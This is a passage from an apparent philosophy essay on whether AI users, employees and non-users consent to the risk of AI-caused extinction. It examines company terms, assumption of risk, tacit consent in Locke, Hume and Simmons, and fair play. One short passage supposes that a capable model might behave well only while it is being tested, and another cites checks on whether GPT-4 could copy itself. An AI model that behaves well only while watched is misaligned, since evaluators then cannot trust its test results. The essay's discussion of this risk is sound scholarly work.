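| Disputes | Individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days; no class actions or jury trials | State or federal courts in San Francisco |
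| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | 18 |

Under their terms, if the subscriber pays $20 a month, OpenAI would owe her at most $240 and Anthropic at most $120. Both companies also use their terms to warn that the chatbot may be wrong and to tell users to check its answers. If she copies a false figure into her tax return without checking it, she has a weak complaint, because she accepted that kind of risk.

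Other companies offer similar terms. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from the standpoint of a consumer in the European Union. Two people checked each service's terms against a list of 59 questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements. All six companies disclaimed any warranty of quality and reserved the right to change the service without notice, so a customer who objects to these conditions can't avoid them by switching among the six.

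Many customers have probably never seen the conditions. Pandit and colleagues cite several studies that found consumers don't read online terms because the terms are long, cumbersome and confusing. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, whom they cite, call this uninformed acceptance "The biggest lie on the Internet".

Carelessness can bind a customer only to what she would have found by reading the contract. Hyams's exception for negligent ignorance leaves room for a developer to argue that people who don't read a contract have only themselves to blame. But if she read every word of either contract, she would learn that the chatbot makes mistakes and that she can't recover much money, and nothing about harm from the systems that the company builds next.

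### From one chatbot to its successors

A few passages come close to mentioning later systems. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and Anthropic tells customers that it conducts frontier research. These passages describe what the companies are trying to do, but a customer doesn't agree to an activity by reading a description of it.

The clauses on training are better evidence for the developer's claim that customers have consented to AI risk. Both companies may use customers' conversations to develop their products unless the customer opts out of training, though Anthropic's opt-out doesn't cover feedback or conversations flagged for safety review. A customer who leaves the setting on has therefore knowingly helped to build the next model. But she has given up a claim over her words without agreeing to bear the model's risks, just as a man who sells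 fertiliser to a chemist hasn't agreed to live next to whatever the chemist makes from it.

Anthropic's lawyers could also point to its broad limit on liability, but a cap on damages isn't permission to cause harm. A ski shop that limits its liability to the price of the hire still wrongs a customer if it knowingly gives her a broken binding. Anthropic's limit covers damages "in any way related to" the service or the customer's conversations, even foreseeable ones, so perhaps a court would apply the cap to harm from a successor trained on those conversations.

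Developers can't easily add an unwritten agreement either. Both companies state that their terms, and the documents those terms include, are the entire agreement on the subject. For OpenAI these documents include the *Service Terms*, which set rules for particular products, such as that users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should verify its information and must not use it to analyse medical images. Someone could still make a separate agreement with OpenAI about the risk of extinction, but not by signing up for a chatbot.

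OpenAI has written a wider release of legal claims into its customer terms when it wanted one. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* describes a service, launched in November 2026, that shows businesses how their websites appear in ChatGPT. Lawyers told Digiday that a business that signed up might have given up claims over content it had published long before. A publisher could therefore have damaged its copyright case against OpenAI by signing up to see data about its website.

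Hours after Digiday first contacted OpenAI, the company narrowed the release to claims connected with a business's own chatbot on the service. A spokesperson said the company had not intended the earlier wording "to cover this scenario", but one of the lawyers, Gary Kibel, thought it was deliberate. Either way, the revised release was limited to the service in question. If a publisher shouldn't lose its copyright claims by signing up for web statistics, a customer who signs up for a chatbot can hardly have given up her claim not to be killed by a different system.

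Even if a customer accepted a 2% risk of catastrophe from the model she uses, Häggström's point about repeated releases would still apply. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through 35 such releases safely is only 49%. To keep the total risk over 35 releases down to 2%, developers would have to limit the risk from each release to about 0.06%.

The releases may come from several companies. If each of the six companies in Pandit and colleagues' study released six models, there would be 36 releases. The subscriber has a contract with one or perhaps two of those companies and no agreement with the others.

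A defender can object that the risks of successive releases may not be independent. The 2% may reflect uncertainty about whether current methods are dangerous at all. If so, each uneventful release is some evidence that they aren't, and the total risk over 35 releases may be well below one half. This objection is reasonable for models of similar ability, but it is weaker when each model can do things the last one couldn't, because the safety of a model that can't escape human control is little evidence about the safety of one that can. Even if the total risk were only 10%, a customer who agreed to 2% would not have agreed to that.

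She also hasn't agreed to the series just because the companies reserve the right to change their services. A patient who lets a surgeon "make any small adjustments needed" has agreed to an extra stitch, but not to a second operation with its own chance of killing her.

### Consent when nobody knows the odds

A doctor can tell a patient that an operation kills one person in fifty. AI developers can't give their customers a comparable figure, as their own documents show. Häggström quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which considers whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" doing so and said that further research was needed to characterise the risks, but still released the model in 2023.

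Häggström compares this with the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but ended their report by calling for more work. The test went ahead, although the people in charge did not yet know that ignition was impossible.

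Testing AI models before release reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. Users kept discovering new abilities in models such as GPT-4 for months after release. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well only while it is being tested, so passing the test would prove little.

People can give informed consent to a risk without knowing its probability accurately. The first patient to receive an experimental drug can't know how likely it is to kill her. She can still consent to that unknown risk, provided the researchers tell her that they don't know the probability, what they fear and why they think the trial is worth running.

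A developer could likewise tell customers that its experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction range from nearly zero to 25%, that nobody can show which is right, and that each new model may change the answer. The subscriber more or less knows this from safety reports and news coverage, but she has never signed anything that mentions it. Most customers are in a worse position. Those who believe that the worst a chatbot can do is give them a bad recipe resemble the farmers who bought the maize.

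Unlike the seed company, which kept its secret, Altman and Amodei signed a public warning. Hyams observes that people tend to excuse missing information when the buyer is to blame for not knowing it. Developers could claim this excuse against a customer who ignored front-page warnings, but it is harder to claim when their own contract with her mentions inaccurate answers and leaves out extinction.

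### Choosing to face a known risk

Developers might have a stronger argument if they relied on what customers do instead of on the contract. In tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, assumption of risk is the doctrine that people can't complain of a harm to which they willingly exposed themselves. Dorfman (2014), in *Assumption of Risk, After All*, gives the example of a traveller who decides to explore the culture of a distant country and falls ill from the unhygienic local food. She has been harmed but not wronged, because the harm resulted from her own free choice.

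Lawyers usually distinguish express assumption of risk, as when a customer signs a waiver, from implied assumption of risk, as when she sees the danger and goes ahead. Dorfman thinks the distinction matters little. For him the core of the doctrine is a person's choice to encounter a known risk, which she can make without any bargain with whoever created the danger. Her choice need not be reasonable, and the doctrine still applies if the other party was careless, since careless defendants have the most use for it.

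Many courts and scholars distrust the doctrine. Critics object that agreeing to be exposed to a danger isn't the same as agreeing to excuse whoever created it. They also distrust the doctrine because employers in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries used it to defeat claims by injured workers, on the theory that the workers had accepted the dangers of the job. Dorfman quotes a legal scholar who wrote in 1906 that a man who found one job dangerous could probably find another. Dorfman nonetheless believes that a fairer version of the doctrine can survive these objections.

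If he is right, it doesn't matter that the contracts don't mention the risk, which helps the developer. The subscriber has read the warnings, so she knows the risk, and by continuing to use the product she seems to have chosen to face it.

The subscriber has chosen to face the risk of bad answers, because she can avoid it by cancelling her subscription. Cancelling won't change the risk of extinction. A skier assumes the risk of breaking a leg on the slope because she could have stayed at home, but nobody can escape a catastrophe that kills everyone by staying at home. Using a chatbot doesn't expose the subscriber to this risk, because she already faced it, as does the farmer, who has never used one.

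*Imposed Risk Controversies* judges customers' risks by what they agreed to, but it treats neighbours differently. If a company brings a new technology to a place where people already live, saying that they have accepted the risk invents a deliberate choice "that never took place". Even paying customers of AI companies are in the neighbours' position when the risk is extinction, because they face it whether or not they buy the product.

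Customers as a group do have a choice, a defender could point out, since a company without income couldn't build its next model. But each customer decides only for herself, and a ChatGPT subscriber is one of about 100 million. Her payments still help to fund the risk, which may matter morally and might give the farmer a complaint against her as well as against the developer. However, they wouldn't give the developer her permission to impose the risk, let alone the farmer's.

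### Whether anyone can agree to such a risk

A stricter objection is that customers could not give this permission even if they tried. It draws on Locke's view that people cannot authorise their own killing, a view Nozick rejects. Hyams treats the matter as unsettled and lists cases people disagree about, such as whether anyone can validly consent to torture.

He suggests that such limits may exist to stop people from agreeing to things that are never or rarely good for them. This explanation fits torture well but AI risk badly, because someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could sensibly accept a 2% chance of being killed by AI. The same bet would be worse for a healthy twenty-year-old, but people that age already accept deadly risks when they climb mountains.

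Even if there are limits on consenting to be killed, a person can probably consent to a few per cent risk of death, just as she can consent to surgery. The objection gets stronger as the probability rises, because permission to do what will almost certainly kill someone differs little, morally, from permission to kill her.

Nozick's view is more convenient for developers because it would let an adult sign away her protection against AI risk, but the contracts that adults have actually signed don't do this. His exception for obligations to other people may also exclude many who would be willing to sign. A mother who owes it to a small child to stay alive and raise him might not be free to accept a serious chance of death, even if she were willing to accept it for herself.

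### People outside the contract

A contract can't take away the rights of someone who is not a party to it. If it could, any two people could sell a third person's car without the owner's consent. Two people can agree to give a third person something, as both companies do when they extend their limits on liability to their suppliers, but they can't agree that the third person will bear a loss.

The companies' own terms depend on this principle. OpenAI requires anyone who opens an account for another person to have the authority to accept the terms on that person's behalf. It also makes businesses promise to cover its costs if third parties bring claims over their use of the service. Anthropic asks its individual customers for a similar promise covering its losses from their use. These promises would be largely pointless if the customers' agreement already ruled out claims by third parties.

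IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September and October 2026, or 15% of a world population of eight billion. The 100 million who pay, including business accounts, are a little over 1%. Even if every weekly user had given fully valid consent to the risk of extinction, the other 6.8 billion people would not have consented by using ChatGPT.

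Counting other companies' customers still leaves out most of the world. According to TVN24, Google counts a billion monthly users of its Gemini app, and Meta said in autumn 2025 that more than a billion people used its assistant each month. These monthly figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's weekly one, and many people must use more than one service. But even if nobody did, the three companies would reach about 3.2 billion people, or 40% of the world.

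Growth won't solve the problem either. Developers might hope that nearly everyone will eventually sign up, since ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion three years later. But the companies' own age limits exclude small children, and even if 99% of humanity signed up, the remaining 80 million people would each keep the same right as before. A large enough majority might be entitled to decide for the rest by voting, but people who sign up for a chatbot aren't voting on whether to impose AI risk.

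### What the three people have agreed to

The subscriber has accepted the chatbot's mistakes, a low limit on the damages she can recover and, with OpenAI, private arbitration of her disputes. She can opt out of arbitration or of having her conversations used for training, or leave the service, but she would still be exposed to an AI catastrophe. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it is inappropriate to speak of informed consent where individuals have no right to opt out.

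A user might also be willing to consent explicitly, by ticking a box stating that a company's present and future systems may kill her, that nobody knows how likely this is, and that she accepts the risk. If she ticked it freely, Nozick would have no reason to call her consent invalid, provided she broke no obligation to anyone else. But her permission lasts only until she withdraws it, which she might do when she cancels her monthly subscription. A company that had spent a year training a model relying on such permission would then have no clear way to respond.

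The office worker may not have agreed to anything. If his employer has bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's contract is with the employer under separate business terms, and an employer can't waive its staff's right not to be killed. If he accepted terms himself, he did so under the kind of pressure that Dazed's *Not everyone wants to use AI* describes, somewhere between encouragement and an order. Even if he had accepted them willingly, he would have agreed to no more than the subscriber does.

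The farmer has no account, has accepted no terms, and has done nothing else that anyone would recognise as express consent. A developer who wants to claim that she agreed would have to infer it from her silence or from the way she lives.

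## Whether silence, residence or market participation is tacit consent

The farmer has signed nothing, but she drives on public roads, sells her crop on the open market and has never complained to an AI company. Tacit consent is real agreement that a person gives by silence or conduct in a setting where people understand these as agreement. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) makes the classic argument that ordinary life can amount to such consent, in this case to government.

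Locke holds that people are naturally free, so only their own consent can subject them to a government. Many people have never expressly joined one, yet he thinks they owe obedience to the laws where they live. He therefore counts any possession or enjoyment of part of a government's territory as tacit consent. Owning land counts, as does a week's lodging or "barely travelling freely on the highway", so in effect merely being in the country is enough.

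Locke's argument depends on land. He holds that the people who form a commonwealth put their land under its jurisdiction along with themselves, so anyone who later enjoys the land must accept those terms. The obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a landowner who has given only tacit consent may sell the land and join another commonwealth, while someone who joined expressly is bound permanently. Living quietly under a country's laws doesn't make someone a member of it. Locke compares such a resident to a guest in a family's house, who must follow its rules while he stays.

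An AI developer has no territory comparable to a government's. The traveller uses a road within the government's jurisdiction, but the farmer's field isn't under OpenAI's jurisdiction, and she uses nothing that belongs to the company. By Locke's reasoning, the subscriber should follow the company's rules while she uses its servers, and she can end the arrangement by no longer using them. But her duty to follow those rules doesn't give the company permission to endanger her. Locke also held that a father can't bind his children by any agreement, so the subscriber's use of the service wouldn't commit her children either.

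In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume made two objections to inferring consent from residence. One is that a person can consent by staying only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. People born under a government generally believe they owe it allegiance by birth, so nobody can infer from their staying what they would have chosen.

The other objection is that most people can't leave. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to emigrate. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. It would be absurd to say that this man accepts the captain's authority by staying on board.

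The farmer cannot escape a risk of extinction, whereas the man in Hume's example could at least leave the ship. Hume's point about choice also applies to people who know more than she does. Someone who has heard for years that advanced AI is inevitable may go along with it without believing that their choice affects anything, and if so, they have not agreed to it.

Hume accepts that tacit consent sometimes occurs. His best example is a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws. The subscriber, who read the warnings before she paid, was similarly informed, but she has no alternative comparable to the foreigner's option of staying at home.

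For Hume, willingly accepting a change after the event doesn't amount to consenting to it. In the English Revolution of 1688, he writes, a majority of seven hundred people changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million. He doesn't doubt that most of the ten million were content, but they had no choice in the matter. Likewise, if most people are content with AI in 2030, that won't show that they permitted anything in 2026.

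Hume still accepts government. He calls consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government can have, but says it has hardly ever existed and concludes that there must be another. A developer could likewise try to justify imposing AI risk on grounds other than consent, such as AI's benefits.

### When silence is an answer

People sometimes agree by saying nothing. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, describes a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance is mandatory. He asks, "Any objections?" and nobody speaks. The board members have given him the right to move the meeting and have taken on a duty to attend it. Their consent is tacit because they expressed it by staying silent, but it is no weaker than if they had shouted "aye".

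Simmons sets five conditions for treating a person's silence as consent:

- It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for her consent, and she is aware of this.
- She has a reasonable period in which to object, and she knows how to do so.
- She knows when that period ends.
- The way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
- Objecting wouldn't have extremely harmful consequences for her.

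If she lacks the knowledge that these conditions require, her silence might just be a misunderstanding. The requirements that objecting be reasonably easy and not too harmful to the objector exclude cases where people stay silent because they can't object or would suffer too much if they did. If the chairman asked objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, or to perform a perfect back handspring, he could infer nothing from the board's silence. But a member who keeps quiet because the chairman makes him nervous, or because he might lose his lift to the station, has still consented.

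Simmons concedes that the line between these cases is blurred, and that a frightened board member's silence could be called genuine but non-binding consent rather than no consent. The chairman gains no right under either description.

AI companies can meet conditions like these. OpenAI's terms give users 30 days to opt out of private arbitration. A user who has read the clause and lets the 30 days pass has tacitly agreed to arbitrate, because she knew what her silence would mean, how to object and by when, and objecting would have taken very little effort. OpenAI has never set a deadline for the public to object to the risk of extinction from AI.

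### Whether anyone asked the public

The closest thing to a request for the public's consent may be the statement on extinction risk that Altman and Amodei signed in 2023. It was widely publicized, but its signers were warning of the risk, not asking the public to accept it. Product launches aren't requests for consent either, since they announce decisions that a company has already made.

*Imposed Risk Controversies* does not treat someone as having accepted a risk by moving to a place where a dangerous plant will foreseeably open later, partly because anyone could then extort money by threatening to start a dangerous project. A developer might make a similar argument about people who heard the warning and carried on as before. But if their silence were consent, a company could obtain permission for any danger by announcing it first.

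People also had no deadline for objecting. Objections to the release of GPT-5 became useless once OpenAI released it in August 2025, but the company hadn't told the public that it would accept objections until then. If a period for objecting never began, it can't have ended, so people's silence so far doesn't show that they consented.

People can object in the ordinary sense by writing to a company, signing an open letter or marching past its offices, and in most democracies this takes little more than an afternoon. But no company has said that it will treat these actions as refusals, and Häggström's published objection didn't stop the work. Companies therefore can't treat the absence of such objections as consent.

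The main reason people haven't tacitly consented to AI is therefore that nobody asked them a question to which silence could be an answer. Hume's famous objection, that refusing is too difficult, is secondary. The farmer has never heard of the risk, so on Simmons's conditions her silence is no more consent than that of a board member who slept through the meeting.

A developer could try to fix this by asking people. Socrates describes such an attempt in Plato's *Crito*, where he imagines the laws of Athens speaking to him. They say that any Athenian who dislikes them may leave with his property once he reaches manhood, and that whoever stays has undertaken to obey. Simmons reports that the philosopher Joseph Tussman thinks a formal choice of this kind would turn residence into consent, because a choice can be voluntary even when the alternative, emigrating, is unpleasant.

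Simmons disagrees. He argues that a government could help the poor to emigrate, but most people value home, family and friends above everything else and can't take these with them. Leaving might therefore be a disaster for them, even if only a small one. He concludes that perhaps no such procedure could make staying a sign of consent.

An AI company could make people a better offer than Athens did, because it could let them refuse and keep things as they are. Suppose it wrote to every adult in the world, explained the risks of its next model in a language each could read, and promised not to release the model if anybody answered "no" by the end of the year. An adult who understood the letter and didn't answer would have consented. But if one adult in a million refused, the company would receive more than five thousand refusals, and even one would oblige it not to release the model. If it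 had promised only to count the refusals, the adults who didn't answer might still have consented for themselves, but the company would have no permission from those who refused or from any child.

### Weaker definitions of tacit consent

Some philosophers think Simmons requires too much for tacit consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, gives Locke a legal reading, on which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. This works well in a restaurant, where a waiter may presume that a diner who orders soup has agreed to pay, because nearly everyone who orders it knows that it costs money. There is no similar reason to presume that a farmer who grows wheat has agreed to a risk of extinction. Even if there were, she could rebut the presumption by saying that she had never heard of the risk.

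Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defends a definition that would suit developers better. He drops the idea that residence is consent and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. He is writing about the legitimacy of governments, and nearly everyone knows that they live under one. Applied to hidden risks, his definition would have the strange result that the sleeping stranger in Railton's example consents to someone playing Russian roulette on her, because she doesn't protest. One could require that people know about a risk before their silence counts as consent, but then the farmer would again not count as consenting.

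Sobel's claim that Nozick firmly rejected tacit consent is better supported for some kinds of tacit consent than for others. In chapter 9 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick tells a satirical story in which people sell shares in the rights over themselves until everyone owns an equal share of everyone else. A few young people refuse to join. Some board members of the corporation running the scheme argue that the young people have already tacitly consented by accepting the benefits of growing up under it and staying in its area. The others realise that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on".

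The line is a joke, and it would be unfair to the chairman, whose board really did agree in silence. In an earlier chapter Nozick mentions an "express or tacit undertaking" to cooperate without making fun of it. In the story he is probably mocking the inference that people who live somewhere and benefit from it have therefore agreed. The young people in the story have also said no, which is a sounder reason than the joke for rejecting the board members' claim. Nobody can infer a person's agreement from how she lives while she is openly refusing.

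The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had mocked "virtual" consent in much the same way. In a passage Simmons quotes, a ruler of Morocco assures his people that they are bound only by laws to which they have virtually consented, since their virtual representative made all those laws, "and I am he". OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity doesn't make it humanity's representative either.

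### Approving, buying and agreeing

The subscriber is awake and informed, and she likes the product. A developer might say that by approving of AI and paying for it, she has shown her agreement as clearly as if she had put it in writing.

Simmons distinguishes consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval, and only the act changes anyone's rights. People can consent to what they dislike. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of his argument, gives the example of a person who goes along with a proposal because he would be embarrassed to be the only one against it.

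This distinction also counts against some critics of tacit consent. Simmons describes a popular argument, going back to Hume, that living in a country can't be consent because spies and outlaws live there too. He replies that an outlaw who hates the government might still have consented to it, just as people can make binding promises they don't intend to keep. So loathing the AI industry doesn't release a critic from an agreement he really made, and by the same reasoning, the subscriber's enthusiasm isn't permission.

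Simmons also describes three kinds of acts that merely "imply" consent. The first kind shows that someone would have consented if asked. The second would be pointless unless the person were ready to consent, as when a man explains at great length that only an idiot would refuse to be governed. The third binds the person as if she had consented. For example, a player who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions even though he never agreed to. Simmons thinks any duty of this third kind comes from fairness or gratitude, not consent.

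Aaronson's published figure of 2% comes close to showing that he would consent if asked. But he was telling his readers what he would accept, and he hasn't given any company permission to go ahead. The subscriber's payments are weaker evidence that she would consent, because she has good reason to buy a useful chatbot even if she wants its maker to stop building new models.

A looser definition of consent doesn't help. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, a summary of the legal philosopher's view, uses the example of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. A visitor typically enters to enjoy the park, without intending to take on an obligation. Raz therefore defines consent by what a person believes. She must believe that her behaviour will change another person's rights or duties, that it will do so because she believes this, and that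 observers will understand it that way. The subscriber believes that her $20 buys a month of access. She doesn't believe that it gives the company a right to endanger her life, and nobody at her bank or the company would understand the payment that way.

Still, purchases do reflect real choices. When people who know the warnings keep paying, developers learn that these customers value the product above its price, and perhaps that the warnings don't frighten them much. Developers would also learn from customers leaving for a more careful company. A planner who ignored this information and guessed what people wanted would probably do worse.

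But knowing what people prefer isn't the same as having their permission. *Imposed Risk Controversies* finds "a logical and ethical gulf" between what people choose voluntarily and what others may impose on them. Someone who would take a risk for a benefit hasn't allowed others to impose that risk whenever they can supply the benefit. Many people would pay to go skydiving, but it would still be wrong to push them out of a plane. The subscriber's purchases may be good evidence of how she weighs AI's benefits against its dangers, but they don't give a developer permission to decide for her.

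### What a dangerous job pays for

The best case for consent through the market is the higher wage that people earn for dangerous work. Nozick says in a parenthesis that people who voluntarily take risky jobs are "compensated" by higher wages whether or not they come to harm. The person in danger gets the money in advance and can turn the job down.

Suppose a roofer's job adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more than a job in a shop. If he knows the danger and could have had the shop job, he has agreed to take that risk for that extra pay. Employers of 10,000 such roofers would pay an extra $10 million a year, and on average one roofer a year would die from the added risk.

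Both workers also face a yearly risk of extinction from AI, *q*. If the roofer's extra risk is *p* and both risks are small, the roofer's total risk from these two sources is about *p* + *q*, and the shop assistant's is *q*. The difference is still *p*, so the roofer's extra pay covers only the danger of falling. Employers have to pay more for a danger only when workers can avoid it by working elsewhere, and no employer offers a job without *q*.

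An engineer at an AI company may earn a very high salary and know more about the risk than anyone. But even her salary can't include a premium for the risk of extinction, because a shoe salesman faces the same risk and gets nothing for it. Her pay reflects rare skills and perhaps long hours.

No developer has offered the farmer any payment for the risk. At the roofer's rate, a developer who imposed a 2% risk of death would owe $200,000 per person, or $1.6 quadrillion for eight billion people, which is more than ten times what the world produces in a year. This calculation is crude because people tend to ask for more per unit of risk as the risk grows, while the poor often accept less money than the rich for the same danger.

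Other prices omit extinction risk for much the same reason wages do. Nozick notes that aircraft noise lowers the value of homes near an airport. Buyers can avoid the noise by choosing a quieter street, but no street is safer from extinction than another. Share prices barely reflect the risk either, because a shareholder who expects to die along with everyone else won't care which of his shares would have been worth more.

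Interest rates might rise in response to AI risk, since people who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save. But people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so a rise in rates wouldn't by itself show which outcome people expected. Even a price that clearly reflected the risk would show only that traders had noticed it, not that they had consented to it.

Paying people for a risk doesn't always mean that they have accepted it, either. When a borderline risk would be very expensive to reduce, *Imposed Risk Controversies* suggests that whoever creates it should perhaps pay a small sum in advance to everyone exposed. Unlike the roofer's wage, this payment isn't part of a bargain. The paper adds that whoever creates the risk should remain liable for any later harm, because the people paid didn't choose the risk.

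### When the employer requires AI

Some employers require their staff to use AI. Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff in April 2025 that using AI was now a baseline expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that he had told his engineers to sign up for AI coding tools within a week and had fired some who had no good reason for failing to do so.

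The office worker believes he is in this position. Simmons mentions a version of the board meeting in which members can object only by resigning and losing their company benefits, and concludes that silence there is no sign of consent. On this view, the office worker's silent use of the assistant doesn't show that he accepts it. An employer may also have the unfair bargaining advantage that Simmons's encyclopedia entry rules out, at least over someone it could replace within a month.

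An employer could answer, with Tussman, that an inconvenient alternative is still an alternative. An engineer with three other job offers can refuse fairly easily, while a clerk with a mortgage and few prospects is much closer to Hume's peasant. But pressure does not cancel every agreement. Most people work because they need the money, and if need made consent invalid, no poor person could make a contract. An agreement also does not fail just because the other party behaves badly. Simmons argues that a promise to a villain can be binding, unless it is a promise to help with his villainy.

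The office worker may have agreed to use the assistant at work, much as he agreed to wear a badge. Whether he did probably depends on how easily he could find another job. But any such agreement covers how he does his work, not the risk of extinction.

### AI that arrives inside other products

Many people use AI without seeking it out. Google now shows AI-written summaries above many of its search results, and someone checking when the next train leaves may read one without noticing that AI wrote it. Such use doesn't meet Simmons's requirement of awareness. If the farmer's search engine added these summaries, she would start using AI without having decided to.

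When a company lets people opt out, their silence can be tacit consent only if they know they have that option. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft over how it added its Copilot assistant to its office software subscriptions. The regulator alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers they could accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, and that customers learned they could keep the old plan at the old price only once they had begun to cancel. If that is right, a customer who did nothing hadn't tacitly agreed even to the assistant, because Microsoft hadn't told her she could keep her plan without it.

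A clear and prominent opt-out would fix this problem. A customer who saw it and left Copilot on would have accepted Copilot, but not the building of more powerful systems, which the opt-out doesn't control.

### Shares and pensions

Investing looks like a stronger form of support than buying, since an investor puts money into a company hoping it will grow. But much investment is automatic. An index fund buys shares in all or most of the companies on a list. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, a list of large American companies, holds Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. If the office worker's employer enrolled him in a pension that uses such a fund, he owns a tiny part of the AI industry and may not know it.

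The subscriber might instead buy shares in an AI company after reading its safety reports. Unlike the public, she would then receive notice of shareholder meetings, a list of proposals and a deadline for voting. If the directors ever put the release of a dangerous model to a vote, explained the risk and said they would treat silence as approval, her silence might meet all of Simmons's conditions. An index fund's manager usually casts the votes for the fund's shares, so even this procedure would seldom reach the office worker.

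A shareholder who knowingly let the release go ahead might thus have consented to the risk to her own life. But she would also have helped to endanger the farmer, which would make her more like Häggström's taxi driver than a passenger. The office worker hasn't helped to decide anything. He may retire on a larger pension because of AI, but receiving the money doesn't mean he agreed to the risk.

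## Whether accepting AI's benefits creates a duty to bear its risks

Even if the office worker hasn't agreed to anything, he might still owe something for the extra pension. Some philosophers think people can acquire duties just by benefiting from what others do. If they are right, a developer could argue that people who enjoy AI's benefits have a duty to bear its risks, whether or not they consented.

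The argument relies on the principle of fair play, which holds that people who benefit from others' cooperation under shared rules owe their own share of the burdens. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated it in his 1955 essay "Are There Any Natural Rights?". He argued that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their liberty, they have a right to the same submission from those who benefit from theirs. The philosopher John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964. He argued that anyone who has accepted the benefits of a scheme has a duty to contribute if the scheme is just, benefits everyone in it, and needs nearly everyone's cooperation. Cooperating must also require some sacrifice from each person, and it must be possible to share in the gains without contributing.

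Simmons (1979) quotes both versions in *The Principle of Fair Play* and notes that Hart requires only that a person benefit, while Rawls requires that she have accepted the benefits.

*Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness* (Arneson, 2011) gives an example in which the principle looks right. Bandits threaten a village, so the villagers take turns standing guard at the edge of the valley, and they all take up arms when the sentry raises the alarm. A villager who sleeps soundly because his neighbours are on watch, but refuses to take his turn, treats them unfairly even if he never promised anything. The example helps a developer who argues that people who accept AI's benefits should bear its risks, because the villager's share of the burdens includes some danger.

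### Entertainment that nobody ordered

Nozick has a particular reason to examine the principle because, in his theory, a group has only the rights its members already held as individuals. The principle would give the group a new right to limit what an outsider does.

Nozick imagines a man whose 364 adult neighbours find a public address system and decide to entertain the neighbourhood. They post a list that gives each adult, including him, one day to play records, read out the news and tell funny stories. Sometimes he opens his window to listen, and laughs at a few of the jokes. For 138 days each person on the list takes their turn, and then his day arrives. Nozick thinks the man doesn't have to take his turn. He may have known all along that 364 days of entertainment weren't worth one day of his own, and he would rather have had neither the entertainment nor the turn.

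One could amend the principle so that it applies only when a person's benefits outweigh the burden of doing his share. The man would then owe his day only if he valued a year of broadcasts more than anything else he could do with that day, such as go hiking. Nozick objects even to this version. The neighbours may enjoy the broadcasts far more than the man does, so it isn't clear that he owes as much as they do. He may also want them to do something else, such as read from the Talmud instead of from philosophy books, and taking his turn would make their plan harder to change. Someone who would prefer slower and safer AI research is in a similar position, since she may benefit from what the companies build and still not want to support the way they build it.

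Nozick also objects to enforcing such duties. He argues that nobody may give a woman a book and then seize money from her to pay for it, even if she has nothing better to spend the money on. The giver has even less reason to demand payment if he throws books into people's houses for exercise, or if the books land there as an unavoidable side effect of something else he does. Much of AI's benefit to people who don't buy it would be a side effect of this kind.

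Nozick also denies that people owe a general debt to society for the language and institutions that long-forgotten people created. If they did, AI developers would owe one of the largest debts, since they trained their models on other people's writing.

Nozick allows that somebody might repair the principle, but he expects any acceptable version to be too complicated to enforce, so it wouldn't "obviate the need for other persons' *consenting*" to cooperate. The neighbours in his example want only a day of the man's time, whereas a developer who relies on fair play wants to put people's lives at risk.

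### When a benefit creates a duty

Simmons replies that Nozick overlooks the difference between accepting a benefit, which means taking it knowingly and willingly, and merely receiving it. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with an experimental drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the man has benefited, but it would be absurd to say he accepted the benefit. Nozick's flying books are also benefits that people merely receive, and Simmons agrees that nobody owes anything for them.

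He thinks accepting benefits can create a duty without consent, and his example is a neighbourhood whose tap water has turned yellow. Most residents vote to dig a public well, but one, Jones, angrily announces that he will have nothing to do with it. The others pay for the well and dig it, and Jones then sneaks out every night to fetch water. Jones hasn't consented to the scheme, but he owes his share because he has gone out of his way to get its benefits.

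The public address system is an intermediate case between the books and the well. Simmons calls its benefits "open", because the man could avoid them only with considerable inconvenience, by staying indoors with the windows shut. If the neighbours had rented a hall and put on shows there, the entertainment would have been "readily available", because he could easily have stayed away. A person can accept an open benefit, but only if she doesn't regard it as forced on her, thinks it worth the burdens that come with it, and understands that a cooperative scheme provides it.

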